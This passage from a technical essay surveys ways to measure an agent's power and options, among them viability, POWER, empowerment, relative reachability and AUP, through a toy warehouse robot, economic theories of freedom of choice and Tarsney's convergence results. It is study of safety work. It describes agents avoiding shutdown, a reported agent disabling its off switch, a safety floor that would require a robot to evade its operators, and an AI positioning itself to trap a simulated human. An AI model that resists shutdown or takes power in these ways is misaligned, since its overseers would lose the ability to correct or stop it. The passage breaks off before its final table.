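Both penalties compare the robot's choice with doing nothing, and neither discounts distant states here. Relative reachability counts only the states the robot can no longer reach. Gaining access incurs no penalty because the robot can still reach every K room from G1, while shutdown cuts off the three K rooms, out of nine states in total. The AUP version has one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 if the robot can reach it, and counts gains as well as losses. Gaining access adds four reachable states, G1 to G3 and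 X. Shutdown also makes four changes, since it removes the three K rooms and adds O.

### Floor, penalty and objective

If the designer uses POWER or empowerment as the robot's objective, the robot takes the key. It does so partly because the key makes it able to crash, and both measures count X as one more place to go.

A robot with an ordinary goal is less predictable. Suppose its rewards are random and γ is just below 1, so that each of the eight states other than S is equally likely to have the highest reward. The robot takes the key if the best state is a G room or X (probability 4/8), does nothing if it is a K room (3/8), and shuts down if it is O (1/8). It therefore avoids shutdown with probability 7/8 but takes the key with probability only 4/8. Thorstad points to this gap between avoiding shutdown and taking power, which exists because the robot can stay on without acquiring anything.

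A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage the robot from taking the key, however heavily the designer weights it. AUP does if the weight λ is high enough. If taking the key adds 0.1 to the task reward, the robot leaves the key alone when λ · 4/9 is greater than 0.1, so λ must be above 0.225. This threshold depends on how the designer scales the penalty. Turner and colleagues divide by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, which is 3 here, rather than by the number of goals. That makes the penalty 4/3 and lowers the threshold to 0.075.

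With any fixed weight λ, the robot takes the key if doing so earns enough reward. The threshold is 0.1 when λ = 0.225 and 1 when λ = 2.25. Nayebi's design removes this threshold by ranking the utilities, but its penalty would apply to the key only if taking it changed one of the auxiliary utilities.

A floor on Λ doesn't trade safety against reward either. If the designer allows only states where Λ is greater than 3, the robot can't take the key, however large the reward. With a floor of 2 or lower, it may take the key freely. The stricter floor blocks access only because the G rooms contain a dangerous action. If the designer replaced the crash with another harmless move, G1 would score 4 and pass, though the robot would gain just as much access.

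The kind of large penalty for *failing* that *Safe Value Functions* describes can replace only the lowest floor. It doesn't discourage the robot from entering G1, where it can still avoid crashing, so no penalty for failing reproduces the floor of 3.

The penalties on change have one advantage over all the scores that describe a single state, because they count lost states even when similar ones replace them. Suppose S had a fourth action, which led to three new rooms arranged like the K rooms, with no way back. Λ, POWER and empowerment would give these rooms the same scores as K1. Relative reachability would give a penalty of 3/12, because the robot has lost three of what are now twelve states, and AUP would give 6/12. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about penalising reductions in empowerment. An agent could replace the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and keep its empowerment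 the same, so the penalty would not register the vase's destruction.

### How the measures treat shutdown

With Λ, the designer decides whether shutdown is acceptable. Heim and colleagues allow any failure set, but for simplicity they use states with no meaningful transitions, where somebody would have to reset or replace the system. O fits this description as well as X does, so a designer who followed it literally would forbid shutdown, even with a floor of zero.

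That could be dangerous. Suppose the operators change their minds and will switch the robot off unless it takes the key. If O is in the failure set, taking the key is the robot's only viable action, so a rule meant to keep the robot safe requires it to evade its operators.

O has an empowerment score of zero, the lowest possible. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats higher empowerment as a sign that an agent is better able to keep itself intact. An operator who needs to switch the agent off may not want it to have that ability.

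POWER gives O a score of 1/2, the average reward of that state, although the robot is stuck there and can't influence anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticises POWER for mixing control with luck. If every goal gave O a reward of 0.95, its POWER would be 0.95, higher than G1's, but the robot would still have no control. The same paper argues that empowerment has the opposite fault because it doesn't depend on any reward, so it can't measure how much of what a person values is still attainable.

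Only Λ can distinguish an orderly shutdown from a crash. If the robot could crash directly from S, X would get the same scores as O on every other measure in the table: 1/2, 0 bits, 3/9 and 4/9. These measures depend on what the robot can do afterwards, which is nothing in both states.

The scores also assume that shutdown is permanent. If the operators instead always restart the robot in K1 one step later, its POWER in O is 3/4 and its two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits, the same as for doing nothing. The relative reachability penalty falls to zero and the AUP penalty to 1/9. A designer who models a routine pause as a terminal state may therefore give the robot an incentive to resist it, and a more accurate model would largely remove that incentive.

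None of the nine states records whether the off switch still works. Operators usually care more about whether they can switch the agent off than about whether it is already off. To use Nayebi's off-switch utility here, the designer would need to split each room into two states, one with a working switch and one without.

### Changing the baseline

The penalties change if the designer compares the robot's choice with the starting state. The robot could reach all nine states from S, so it can only lose states. Doing nothing loses six, taking the key loses only S and O, and shutdown loses eight. The penalties are therefore 6/9, 2/9 and 8/9 under both relative reachability and AUP. Raising the weight now favours taking the key.

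Experiments with this baseline have given mixed results on shutdown. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off switch, but no agent with this baseline did so in Krakovna and colleagues' version, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible there. In the warehouse, all three choices are irreversible, and taking the key closes off the least.

Now suppose the baseline is still inaction, but inaction leads to shutdown and the robot has to act to reach K1 or G1.

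| Penalty when shutdown is the default | Stay on (K1) | Gain access (G1) | Shut down (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| AUP | 4/9 | 8/9 | 0 |

AUP no longer penalises shutdown, and it penalises access twice as much as before. The earlier shutdown penalty therefore came from the default, not from AUP in general. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down, and AUP produces each result here under the matching default.

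Relative reachability now gives a small penalty for staying on, because a robot that has left O behind can't reach it. The penalty disappears if the designer treats shutdown as the end of the episode rather than a state to reach. Such details have affected experiments too. Krakovna and colleagues note that their off-switch results don't hold in another test environment, where interrupting the agent leaves it stuck instead of ending the episode.

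The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines give the same penalty for the robot's first move but different penalties afterwards. Suppose the robot has taken the key and earns 0.1 at every step it spends in a G room, with γ = 0.99 for the task. If the baseline is a robot that has done nothing since the start, AUP penalises the real robot by λ · 4/9 at every step, so the threshold for λ is still 0.225. With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs the penalty only once, while its discounted reward adds up to 10, so λ would have to exceed 22.5 for the penalty to outweigh the reward.

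The stepwise baseline also penalises giving up the new rooms. Doing nothing in G1 keeps all seven states reachable, while going to K1 loses four of them, for a penalty of 4/9. Relative reachability gives the same penalty, so a robot penalised only for losses can gain access without penalty but is penalised for giving it up. Flo notes in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to offset unwanted delayed effects. In this example, it also discourages the robot from handing back the key.

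### Changing the discount

POWER favours the key at every discount factor. In K1 it is always 3/4, because the robot can reach any of the three rooms in one step and stay there. In G1 the robot can choose among four states in one step, so its POWER is at least 4/5, rising to 7/8 as γ approaches 1. Shortening the horizon to one step doesn't change the ranking under empowerment either, with 1.58 bits for K1 and 2 bits for G1.

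Discounting changes the result for relative reachability. With a reachability discount of 0.9, K1 has a reachability of 1 for a robot already there but 0.9 for one in G1, and the other two K rooms drop from 0.9 to 0.81. The penalty for access is then 0.28/9, or about 0.03, and a weight above 3.2 would deter the robot. But this penalizes the longer walk back to the K rooms, not the new access. At a discount of 0.99, the longer walk reduces reachability so little that the weight would have to exceed 30 to deter the robot.

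With a discount of 0.9, the AUP penalties barely change, from 0.44 for both choices to 0.43 for access and 0.42 for shutdown. AUP still penalises both choices heavily, so only the exact tie in the first table was a coincidence of the example.

### Changing the crash

If the designer forgets to list X as a failure, Λ is 4 for all three choices and can't distinguish them. The other measures don't use the failure set, so their scores stay the same.

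The designer could instead leave X out of the count because nobody wants the robot to crash. G1's POWER then falls to 6/7 and its empowerment to 2.58 bits, but both measures still favour the key. The AUP penalty for access also falls, from 4/9 to 3/8, so the weight needed to deter the robot rises from 0.225 to 0.267. Leaving out a bad option therefore makes access look less serious, because AUP had been penalising the robot for gaining the ability to crash.

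With X left out, a robot with an ordinary random goal now takes the key for three goals in seven, does nothing for another three and shuts down for one. Access was the most common choice in the original example only because some random goals made crashing the best outcome. Access still scores higher on POWER because POWER also counts the K rooms the robot can reach from G1.

The crash matters more if the robot can make mistakes. Suppose that in the G rooms, one action in ten is replaced by one chosen at random from the four, so that every step there carries at least a one in forty chance of crashing. The measures now respond very differently:

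- Under the strict definition of viability, no G room is viable, because no policy there avoids X with certainty. Λ falls from 3 to 0, and even the lowest floor forbids taking the key.
- The relative reachability penalty for access rises from 0 to only 0.009. A robot that heads straight back to K1 gets there about 97% of the time, so it has hardly lost anything.
- With γ near 1, G1's POWER is 0.79, still above K1's 0.75. The robot can't stay in a G room forever without crashing, so its only lasting options are the K rooms and X, and the whole advantage over K1 comes from counting X.

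If X is worth 0 under every goal, G1's POWER drops to 0.73 and doing nothing scores higher. In this version, whether an agent that maximises POWER takes the key depends entirely on whether any goals in the distribution reward a crash.

### Disagreement in random environments

The warehouse was built to make the measures disagree, so it can't show how often they disagree elsewhere. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* provides some evidence from random environments. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig generated 1,000 of them, with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. The person's possible goals were the five outcomes.

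Each state received three scores: empowerment, a score based on how likely the person was to attain each goal, and *goal revelation*, which measured how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happened. Empowerment and the attainment-based score had an average rank correlation of 0.58. The best state was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under goal revelation and the attainment-based score in 41.8%.

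With 50 states to choose from, chance would give about 2% agreement, so the measures clearly have something in common. The state with the best attainment-based score was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the simulation made agreement more likely, because every outcome was something the person might want.

When some outcomes are irrelevant, the gap can be much larger. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. One interface has seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options, so empowerment is 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other interface lets the person attain whichever goal they have, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would give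 them the switches.

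## Whether options can be counted at all

The person with seven useless switches scored well because empowerment counted every combination of settings as a separate result. Each measure depends on a similar decision about what counts as a single option. Changing that decision can change the score even when the agent and its surroundings stay the same.

### Units and duplicates

Suppose a drone is flying inside a hangar. Its pilot chooses a thrust setting a between 0 and 1, which fixes the speed of the propellers. Near the roof the drone has to thrust gently, so the viable settings run from 0 to 0.4. Near the ground it has to thrust hard, so the viable settings run from 0.7 to 1. Λ is the length of the viable range, so the drone seems to have more room for error near the roof.

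But lift grows with the square of propeller speed, so another engineer could just as reasonably describe the same drone by its lift, a².

| | Near the roof | Near the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Viable settings, a | 0 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Λ measured in a | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Viable lifts, a² | 0 to 0.16 | 0.49 to 1 |
| Λ measured in a² | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The ranking has reversed, although the drone can do exactly what it could before. A minimum of λ = 0.35 keeps it away from the ground if the engineer measures speed, and away from the roof if the engineer measures lift.

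Dividing the range into steps doesn't help, because the steps need a unit too. In steps of 0.1 in a, there are five viable settings near the roof and four near the ground, but in steps of 0.1 in a², there are two near the roof and six near the ground. The entropy bonus has the same weakness for continuous actions, since the highest entropy a safe policy can have is the logarithm of the viable volume.

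If the viable actions in one state include all those in another, the first set's volume is at least as large whichever scale the engineer uses. This doesn't help compare the drone's two ranges, because neither includes the other.

Separate actions have no units, but a designer can list the same action twice. Suppose a robot at a junction can safely go left or right, and its software accepts "right" and "turn right" as different commands. Λ is then 3 instead of 2. If the robot is rewarded only for the entropy of its commands, and the two roads are otherwise alike, it will use the three commands equally often and turn right two-thirds of the time.

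A designer can also duplicate states. If the warehouse model recorded whether a lamp was on in each K room, and the robot could switch the lamps, the relative reachability penalty for shutdown would rise from 3/9 to 6/12. Dreamland inflates POWER in much the same way.

### Ranking menus by the freedom they offer

Economists came across this problem while trying to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, look for a way to rank menus of options by how much freedom they give the person choosing. They start from three conditions:

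1. **No choice:** all menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
2. **Expansion:** two different items offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. **Independence:** adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these conditions allow only one ranking, by number of items. Tea alone ties with milk alone because neither offers a choice. By independence, adding coffee to both preserves the tie, so the pair of tea and coffee ties with the pair of milk and coffee. Coffee alone also ties with juice alone, so adding milk to both shows that milk and coffee tie with milk and juice. Tea and coffee therefore tie with milk and juice, and the same argument works for any two pairs. Expansion ranks tea and coffee above tea alone, so by independence tea, coffee and milk rank above tea and milk, and therefore above every other pair, since all pairs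 tie. Repeating these steps covers menus of any size.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting "naive". Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, so at least one of the conditions must be dropped. They suggested dropping independence because it ignores how similar the items are. A train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom. If we add a red car to both menus, independence implies that a blue car and a red car offer as much freedom as a train and a red car, which is hard to believe.

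Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice condition instead. The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* quotes his example of someone who would like to walk home. In one case the person may only walk, and in the other the person may only hop on one leg. Neither case offers a choice, but Sen finds it absurd to call the person equally free in both.

An obvious response is to take the quality of options into account by counting an extra item only if some reasonable person might prefer it to everything else on the menu. The survey describes a proof by Jones and Sugden that this rule conflicts with the no-choice condition, under which all one-item menus offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Under the rule, adding walking to a menu with only hopping increases freedom, but adding hopping to a menu with only walking doesn't. The two-item menu therefore offers more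 freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone. So walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone, which violates the no-choice condition.

Van Hees tries to account for similarity without using preferences. In his approach, a new item adds more freedom the further it is from the items already on the menu. If that distance is measured to the nearest item on the menu, the approach leads to a contradiction with only four items, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks.

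A menu offering only one week ties with a menu offering only four weeks. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding it to both menus makes {1, 3} better than {3, 4}. Two weeks is equally far from both new menus, so adding it preserves the ranking, and {1, 2, 3} is better than {2, 3, 4}. But adding two weeks first and three weeks second reverses this ranking under the same rule. Using the distance to the furthest item also leads to a contradiction, as does every other version that van Hees examines.

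### What the options are for

These difficulties partly come from trying to value options without asking why anyone would want them. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who picks a menu now and an item from it later. The person has a preference for flexibility if they always consider a menu at least as good as any part of it. They may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which wouldn't happen if they already knew what they would pick.

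Kreps adds a consistency condition, which is that an item that adds nothing to a small menu also adds nothing to a larger menu containing it. The person then behaves as if unsure of their own future tastes, and values a menu M at

V(M) = Σₛ max over x in M of uₛ(x).

Here s ranges over the possible future tastes, and uₛ(x) is the utility of item x under taste s, already multiplied by that taste's weight. Suppose an umbrella contributes 6 to this sum because it might rain, and sunglasses contribute 4 because it might be sunny. A bag with both is worth 10. A second umbrella would add a third item but leave the value at 10.

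POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes and the policies available from a state in place of the menu. Duplicate options therefore don't have to raise it. If an agent can settle in either of two places, adding a copy of one raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4 when the copy's reward is assumed to be independent, but leaves it at 2/3 when the copy always has the same reward as the original.

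The weights are harder to justify. Doubling the probability of a taste and halving its utilities leaves the value of every menu unchanged, so we can't infer how likely each taste is from a person's choices among menus. Kreps's model doesn't even determine a unique set of tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini obtain a unique set in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by letting the person choose from a richer set of menus.

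Research on diversity offers another way to ignore copies. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Nehring and Puppe value a set of species by adding up the values of all the attributes found in at least one of the species, counting each attribute once. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. An exact copy of a species adds no value because it has no new attributes.

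The same method could apply to a car's emergency manoeuvres. Suppose slowing down is worth 3, leaving the lane is worth 3, and the details unique to each manoeuvre are worth 1. Braking gently and braking hard are then worth 5 together, while braking gently and swerving are worth 8. Counting the options would score both pairs 2.

This flexibility requires a lot of information. Ten objects have 1,023 possible attributes, one for each non-empty group of objects that might share something, whereas comparing the objects in pairs would need at most 90 numbers. Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity* that pairwise comparisons are enough only if the attributes have a simple structure, such as a biological classification in which groups are either nested or separate.

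Nehring and Puppe also describe measures that depend on how evenly a population is spread over its types. These can give an "effective number" of actions for an agent that uses some more often than others. Suppose one agent divides its choices 60/30/10 among three actions and another divides them 50/50 between two. The measure based on Shannon entropy gives 2.45 effective actions for the first agent and 2 for the second. Another version, which depends only on the most common action, gives 1.67 and 2. Nehring and Puppe note that nobody has explained what should determine the choice between such versions.

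### When an open option is worth its cost

A count of options also doesn't show how much reward an agent should give up to keep one. Economists have an answer for decisions that can't be undone. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyse whether to develop wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain but will become clearer with time.

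Suppose the owner of a wetland would earn 10 this year by draining it. From next year, a drained wetland will be worth either 40 more or 30 less than an intact one, with equal probability. If the owner waits, they will know which before deciding.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never drain | 0 |
| Drain now | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Wait a year, then drain without learning anything | 5 |
| Wait a year, then drain only if it pays | 20 |

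Waiting is better than draining now, even though draining now looks profitable. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 5 to 20, and the difference of 15 is the *quasi-option value*. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The owner should wait unless draining at once would earn more than 15 this year.

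The result requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the owner could restore the wetland for free, draining now and restoring it if necessary would be worth 30, so there would be no reason to wait. If the owner would learn nothing new by waiting, draining now would also be better.

The source of the information also matters. *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences whether or not they developed the land. If the only way to learn is to drain a small part of the wetland, leaving all of it untouched keeps the option open, but people never learn whether to use it.

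The argument for AUP has a similar structure because it relies on designers later discovering what they should have asked for. An agent can therefore be justified in giving up some reward to keep an option open, if the designers might learn something that makes them want it. But this isn't a reason to maximise the number of options, since twenty more ways to drain the wetland would add nothing to the 15.

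### Comparing sets without a number

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* instead compares the options directly, without reducing them to a number. It uses decision trees of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A strategy determines a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome, so every position in the tree has a set of attainable lotteries. The agent can randomise, so the set also contains every mixture of those lotteries. Two commands that do the same thing lead to the same lottery, so duplicates add nothing to the set. The units of thrust don't matter either, because the comparison involves only outcomes and their probabilities.

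Tarsney then considers an agent that maximises expected utility but whose goals are unknown. He models those goals as a random utility function. The function's distribution has to treat all outcomes alike, allow every assignment of utilities, and give zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities don't have to be independent.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions, one of which ranks above the other in power. The ranking is *weakly convergent* if, under every distribution that meets the conditions, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position under every such distribution, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

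| Ranking | X has more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, away from its edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides, once some outcomes swap labels | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries lie inside X's set, away from its edges, once some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

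Suppose X offers every lottery that Y does and at least one more. Y's set of lotteries has no gaps or dents, so a flat surface can separate it from the extra lottery. That surface corresponds to a utility function under which the extra lottery is better than anything in Y. Slightly different utility functions give the same result, so there is a positive probability that the agent strictly prefers X. Under any other utility function, X is at least as good because it includes all of Y's lotteries.

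For example, suppose Y offers tea or coffee, and X offers tea, coffee or juice. If the agent is never indifferent between drinks, juice is its favourite a third of the time, and it chooses X. Otherwise X and Y tie, and it chooses at random. It therefore chooses X with probability 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 2/3.

Interiority removes the ties because X extends beyond Y in every direction, so it always offers the agent something better. If we shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one in the agent's favourite lottery in Y, the improved lottery is still in X. More money or energy might expand the agent's options in this way if it helps with every goal. Under interiority, the agent would also accept a small enough loss or risk to reach X, while under inclusion it might not accept any.

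Tarsney applies these rankings to survival. After the agent is destroyed, only one lottery is left. If the living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, survival ranks higher by inclusion, and usually by interiority too. Free information also never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the rankings by inclusion and interiority don't apply to them.

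Permuted inclusion covers more cases by letting outcomes swap labels. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, so any set and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the agent's favourite lottery. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make its best one worse, so the larger set is at least as likely to contain the favourite.

A door that offers more lotteries isn't necessarily more likely to be chosen. Suppose one door leads to tea, coffee or juice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second door lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same drinks, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If tea and coffee swap labels, the first door's lottery becomes one of the second door's two, so the second door ranks higher because it also offers another lottery. But compared with the first door, both of its lotteries only shift some probability from tea to coffee.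 An agent that prefers tea to coffee picks the first door and one that prefers coffee picks the second, so the doors are equally popular.

Permuted interiority avoids this. The proof starts from a utility function for which Y and its relabelled copy are equally good. X contains the copy in its interior, so it offers something strictly better than both. A small change to the utilities can make Y slightly better than its copy while leaving X better still, so agents with these utilities prefer X. Some agents will still prefer Y because they care mainly about an outcome that Y makes likely and X doesn't.

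Swapping labels also brings back part of the original problem, because it treats every listed outcome as equally likely to matter. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller lists tea in a blue cup and tea in a green cup as one outcome or two.

### Why no ranking covers every case

All four rankings leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, since no ranking that covers every pair can be weakly convergent while also being strictly convergent wherever it puts one position above another.

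His proof compares two kinds of control. With ten outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4. The better position depends on what the agent's goals are like:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
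|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of agent are compatible with treating all outcomes alike. A distribution that puts all its probability on one kind violates the condition that nothing is ruled out, but a distribution can satisfy that condition and still put a probability arbitrarily close to 1 on that kind. So no assumption of pure ignorance can settle which position a random agent will probably choose.

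POWER ranks every pair because it assumes a particular distribution over goals. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, boosting an outcome has an average value of 0.57 and ruling one out 0.55. If most agents are easy to please, the order reverses. POWER therefore partly measures the assumed goals, and anyone who reports it should also report the distribution.

An agent's choice is easier to predict when one option leads to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The lotteries available to an agent with absolute power include those available under every other option, so an agent that maximizes expected utility can't do better by choosing differently. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney therefore expects his results to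 predict less in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't control everything.

Even then, the strength of the incentive varies. Absolute power would raise the hard-to-please agent's expected utility from 0.25 to 1. An easy-to-please agent that can already rule out its one bad outcome would gain nothing from more power, so it wouldn't give anything up to get it. An agent could also dislike the act of seeking power, which Tarsney's model leaves out.

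One person can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all give way to whoever suggested a different topping, so each of them could bring about any outcome. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power to secure an outcome limits everyone else's power to prevent it.

### Giving the number a meaning

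Many designers will still need a number, for instance to set a floor or a penalty. Counting distinct outcomes instead of actions, as empowerment already does, would stop "right" and "turn right" from counting as two options. But designers would then have to choose units for the outcomes instead of the actions. With a sensor that distinguishes propeller speeds 0.01 apart, there would be about 40 outcomes near the hangar roof and 30 near the ground. With one that distinguishes lifts 0.01 apart, there would be about 16 near the roof and 51 near the ground.

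Grouping similar outcomes doesn't remove this difficulty. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting items into as few groups of similar items as possible and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that, by this count, a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine, since each pair forms two groups. Similarity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. In a long row of greys, neighbouring shades may look the same even though the first and last are clearly different.

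Weighting options by goals works better than simply counting them, because it can ignore duplicates, useless switches and hopping home while still crediting options that somebody might want. It suits a warehouse whose operator can list the jobs a robot may have to do next. It is less suitable when nobody knows which goals to include, the situation in which a simple count seemed most attractive. Ignoring duplicates also means giving up the counting argument about shutdown, as Thorstad noted in the case of Dreamland.

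Control engineers can do better by specifying what could go wrong with the agent's actions. Heim and colleagues suggest that a margin above bare viability is useful when engineers expect certain kinds of disturbance. A model of those disturbances gives volume a physical meaning. Suppose a fault makes the drone's motor run at a random speed, with every setting a equally likely. The speed then has a 0.4 probability of being viable near the roof and 0.3 near the ground. An engineer who measures lift instead of speed gets the same answer, because 40% of the random speeds still produce a lift of 0.16 or less.

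If the fault is instead in the flight software, causing the software to request a random *lift*, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.51. Each scale now corresponds to a different fault, and engineers can test the drone to find out which fault is more common. Duplicate commands also stop mattering, as long as the model assigns probabilities to physical movements rather than to command names in the software.

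This works only if the measure matches the disturbance. A single viable range of width 0.4 lets the pilot aim for the middle and be off by 0.2 in either direction. Four separate ranges of width 0.1 have the same total volume but allow an error of only 0.05. A completely random command is equally likely to be safe in both cases, but a slightly inaccurate one is more likely to be safe with the single range. For small errors, it is better to calculate the largest error the agent can tolerate, as Heim and Spröwitz did for their running models, or the probability of failure.

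A noise model also covers only mistakes in carrying out an action. If a robot always moves exactly as intended, volume in this sense gives no reason to keep more than one viable action, even if its operators may later want it to do something else. Valuing that flexibility requires some idea of what the operators might want.

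## Counting the options of humans instead

Most of the measures so far count the agent's options. If the danger is that people lose control, it may be better to count people's options and have the agent protect or increase them. The change matters only if the two counts can conflict, and some experiments suggest they often do.

### When one agent's options cost another's

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two simulated agents in the same maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They used this procedure:

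1. Draw a random reward function for the human and find its best policy in a world without a trained AI.
2. Freeze that policy, draw an unrelated reward function for the AI, and find the AI's best policy given how the human behaves.
3. For every pair of positions, calculate how much reward each agent can expect, and average over many draws.

Freezing the human's policy represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. The human's POWER therefore measures how well their old policy works once the AI has arrived.

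The maze had 31 open squares, which gives 961 pairs of positions if the agents can share a square. The researchers checked whether the pairs that were good for one agent were also good for the other. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

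All four correlations are negative, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. For example, when the short-sighted agents could share squares, the human had a POWER of 0.680 with the AI in a nearby corridor but 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where the AI could move in more directions.

Blocking made the short-sighted agents' interests less opposed, because both lost options when they stood next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents' interests more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from sealing the exit. This advantage appeared quite abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

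The set-up makes conflict likely. Each reward depends on both agents' positions, so the human cares as much about the AI's position as about its own. An AI pursuing its own goals can therefore spoil the human's plans just by moving. The human also never adapts. The experiments are good evidence that unrelated goals can lead to conflict over options, but they don't show how common such conflict would be among people and machines that mostly care about different things.

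### Assistants that empower one person

In 2017, Salge and Polani discussed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot can keep a person's empowerment high without knowing what the person wants, but it needs a way to estimate empowerment, which is hard to calculate outside small environments.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two approximations. Du and colleagues (2020) measured how much a person's final state would vary if the person acted at random. Someone walking at random in a closed room always ends up in the room, but if a robot opens the door, the end points vary more. Myers and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network on which later states follow from which actions, much as EELMA does for language-model agents.

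*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that starts out right, but then make a decision the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues reason that predictable text carries little information about what will happen later, so a programmer who writes it gains little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

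The Empower method takes existing programs, cuts each one off at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. Empower then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.24. With η = 0.32 the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

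In a simulation, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Training with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues then ran a blinded study with 18 people, using η = 4, which allows much longer suggestions.

| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
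| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

This is a practical result from a very simple rule, but it's weaker evidence about empowerment. The comparison assistant was an untrained model with a cap on the length of its suggestions, so people may just have preferred shorter suggestions. The study also didn't measure whether anyone could do more afterwards. Mathematically, too, predictability gives only an upper limit on empowerment, so writing a hard-to-predict piece of text might give the programmer a lot of influence or almost none.

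Users' preferences may also be a poor substitute for counting their options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that some conversations carry a meaningful potential to disempower the user. It warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment.

### The person next to the user

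An assistant can also disempower other people while empowering its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. The assistant can do this without intending to, or even knowing that the others exist.

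The researchers tested the problem on randomly generated 5 by 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square, which then moved, and boxes blocked some paths. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions influenced future states less than they would have with an assistant that acted at random.

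The table shows how often this happened, with 100 grids for each row.

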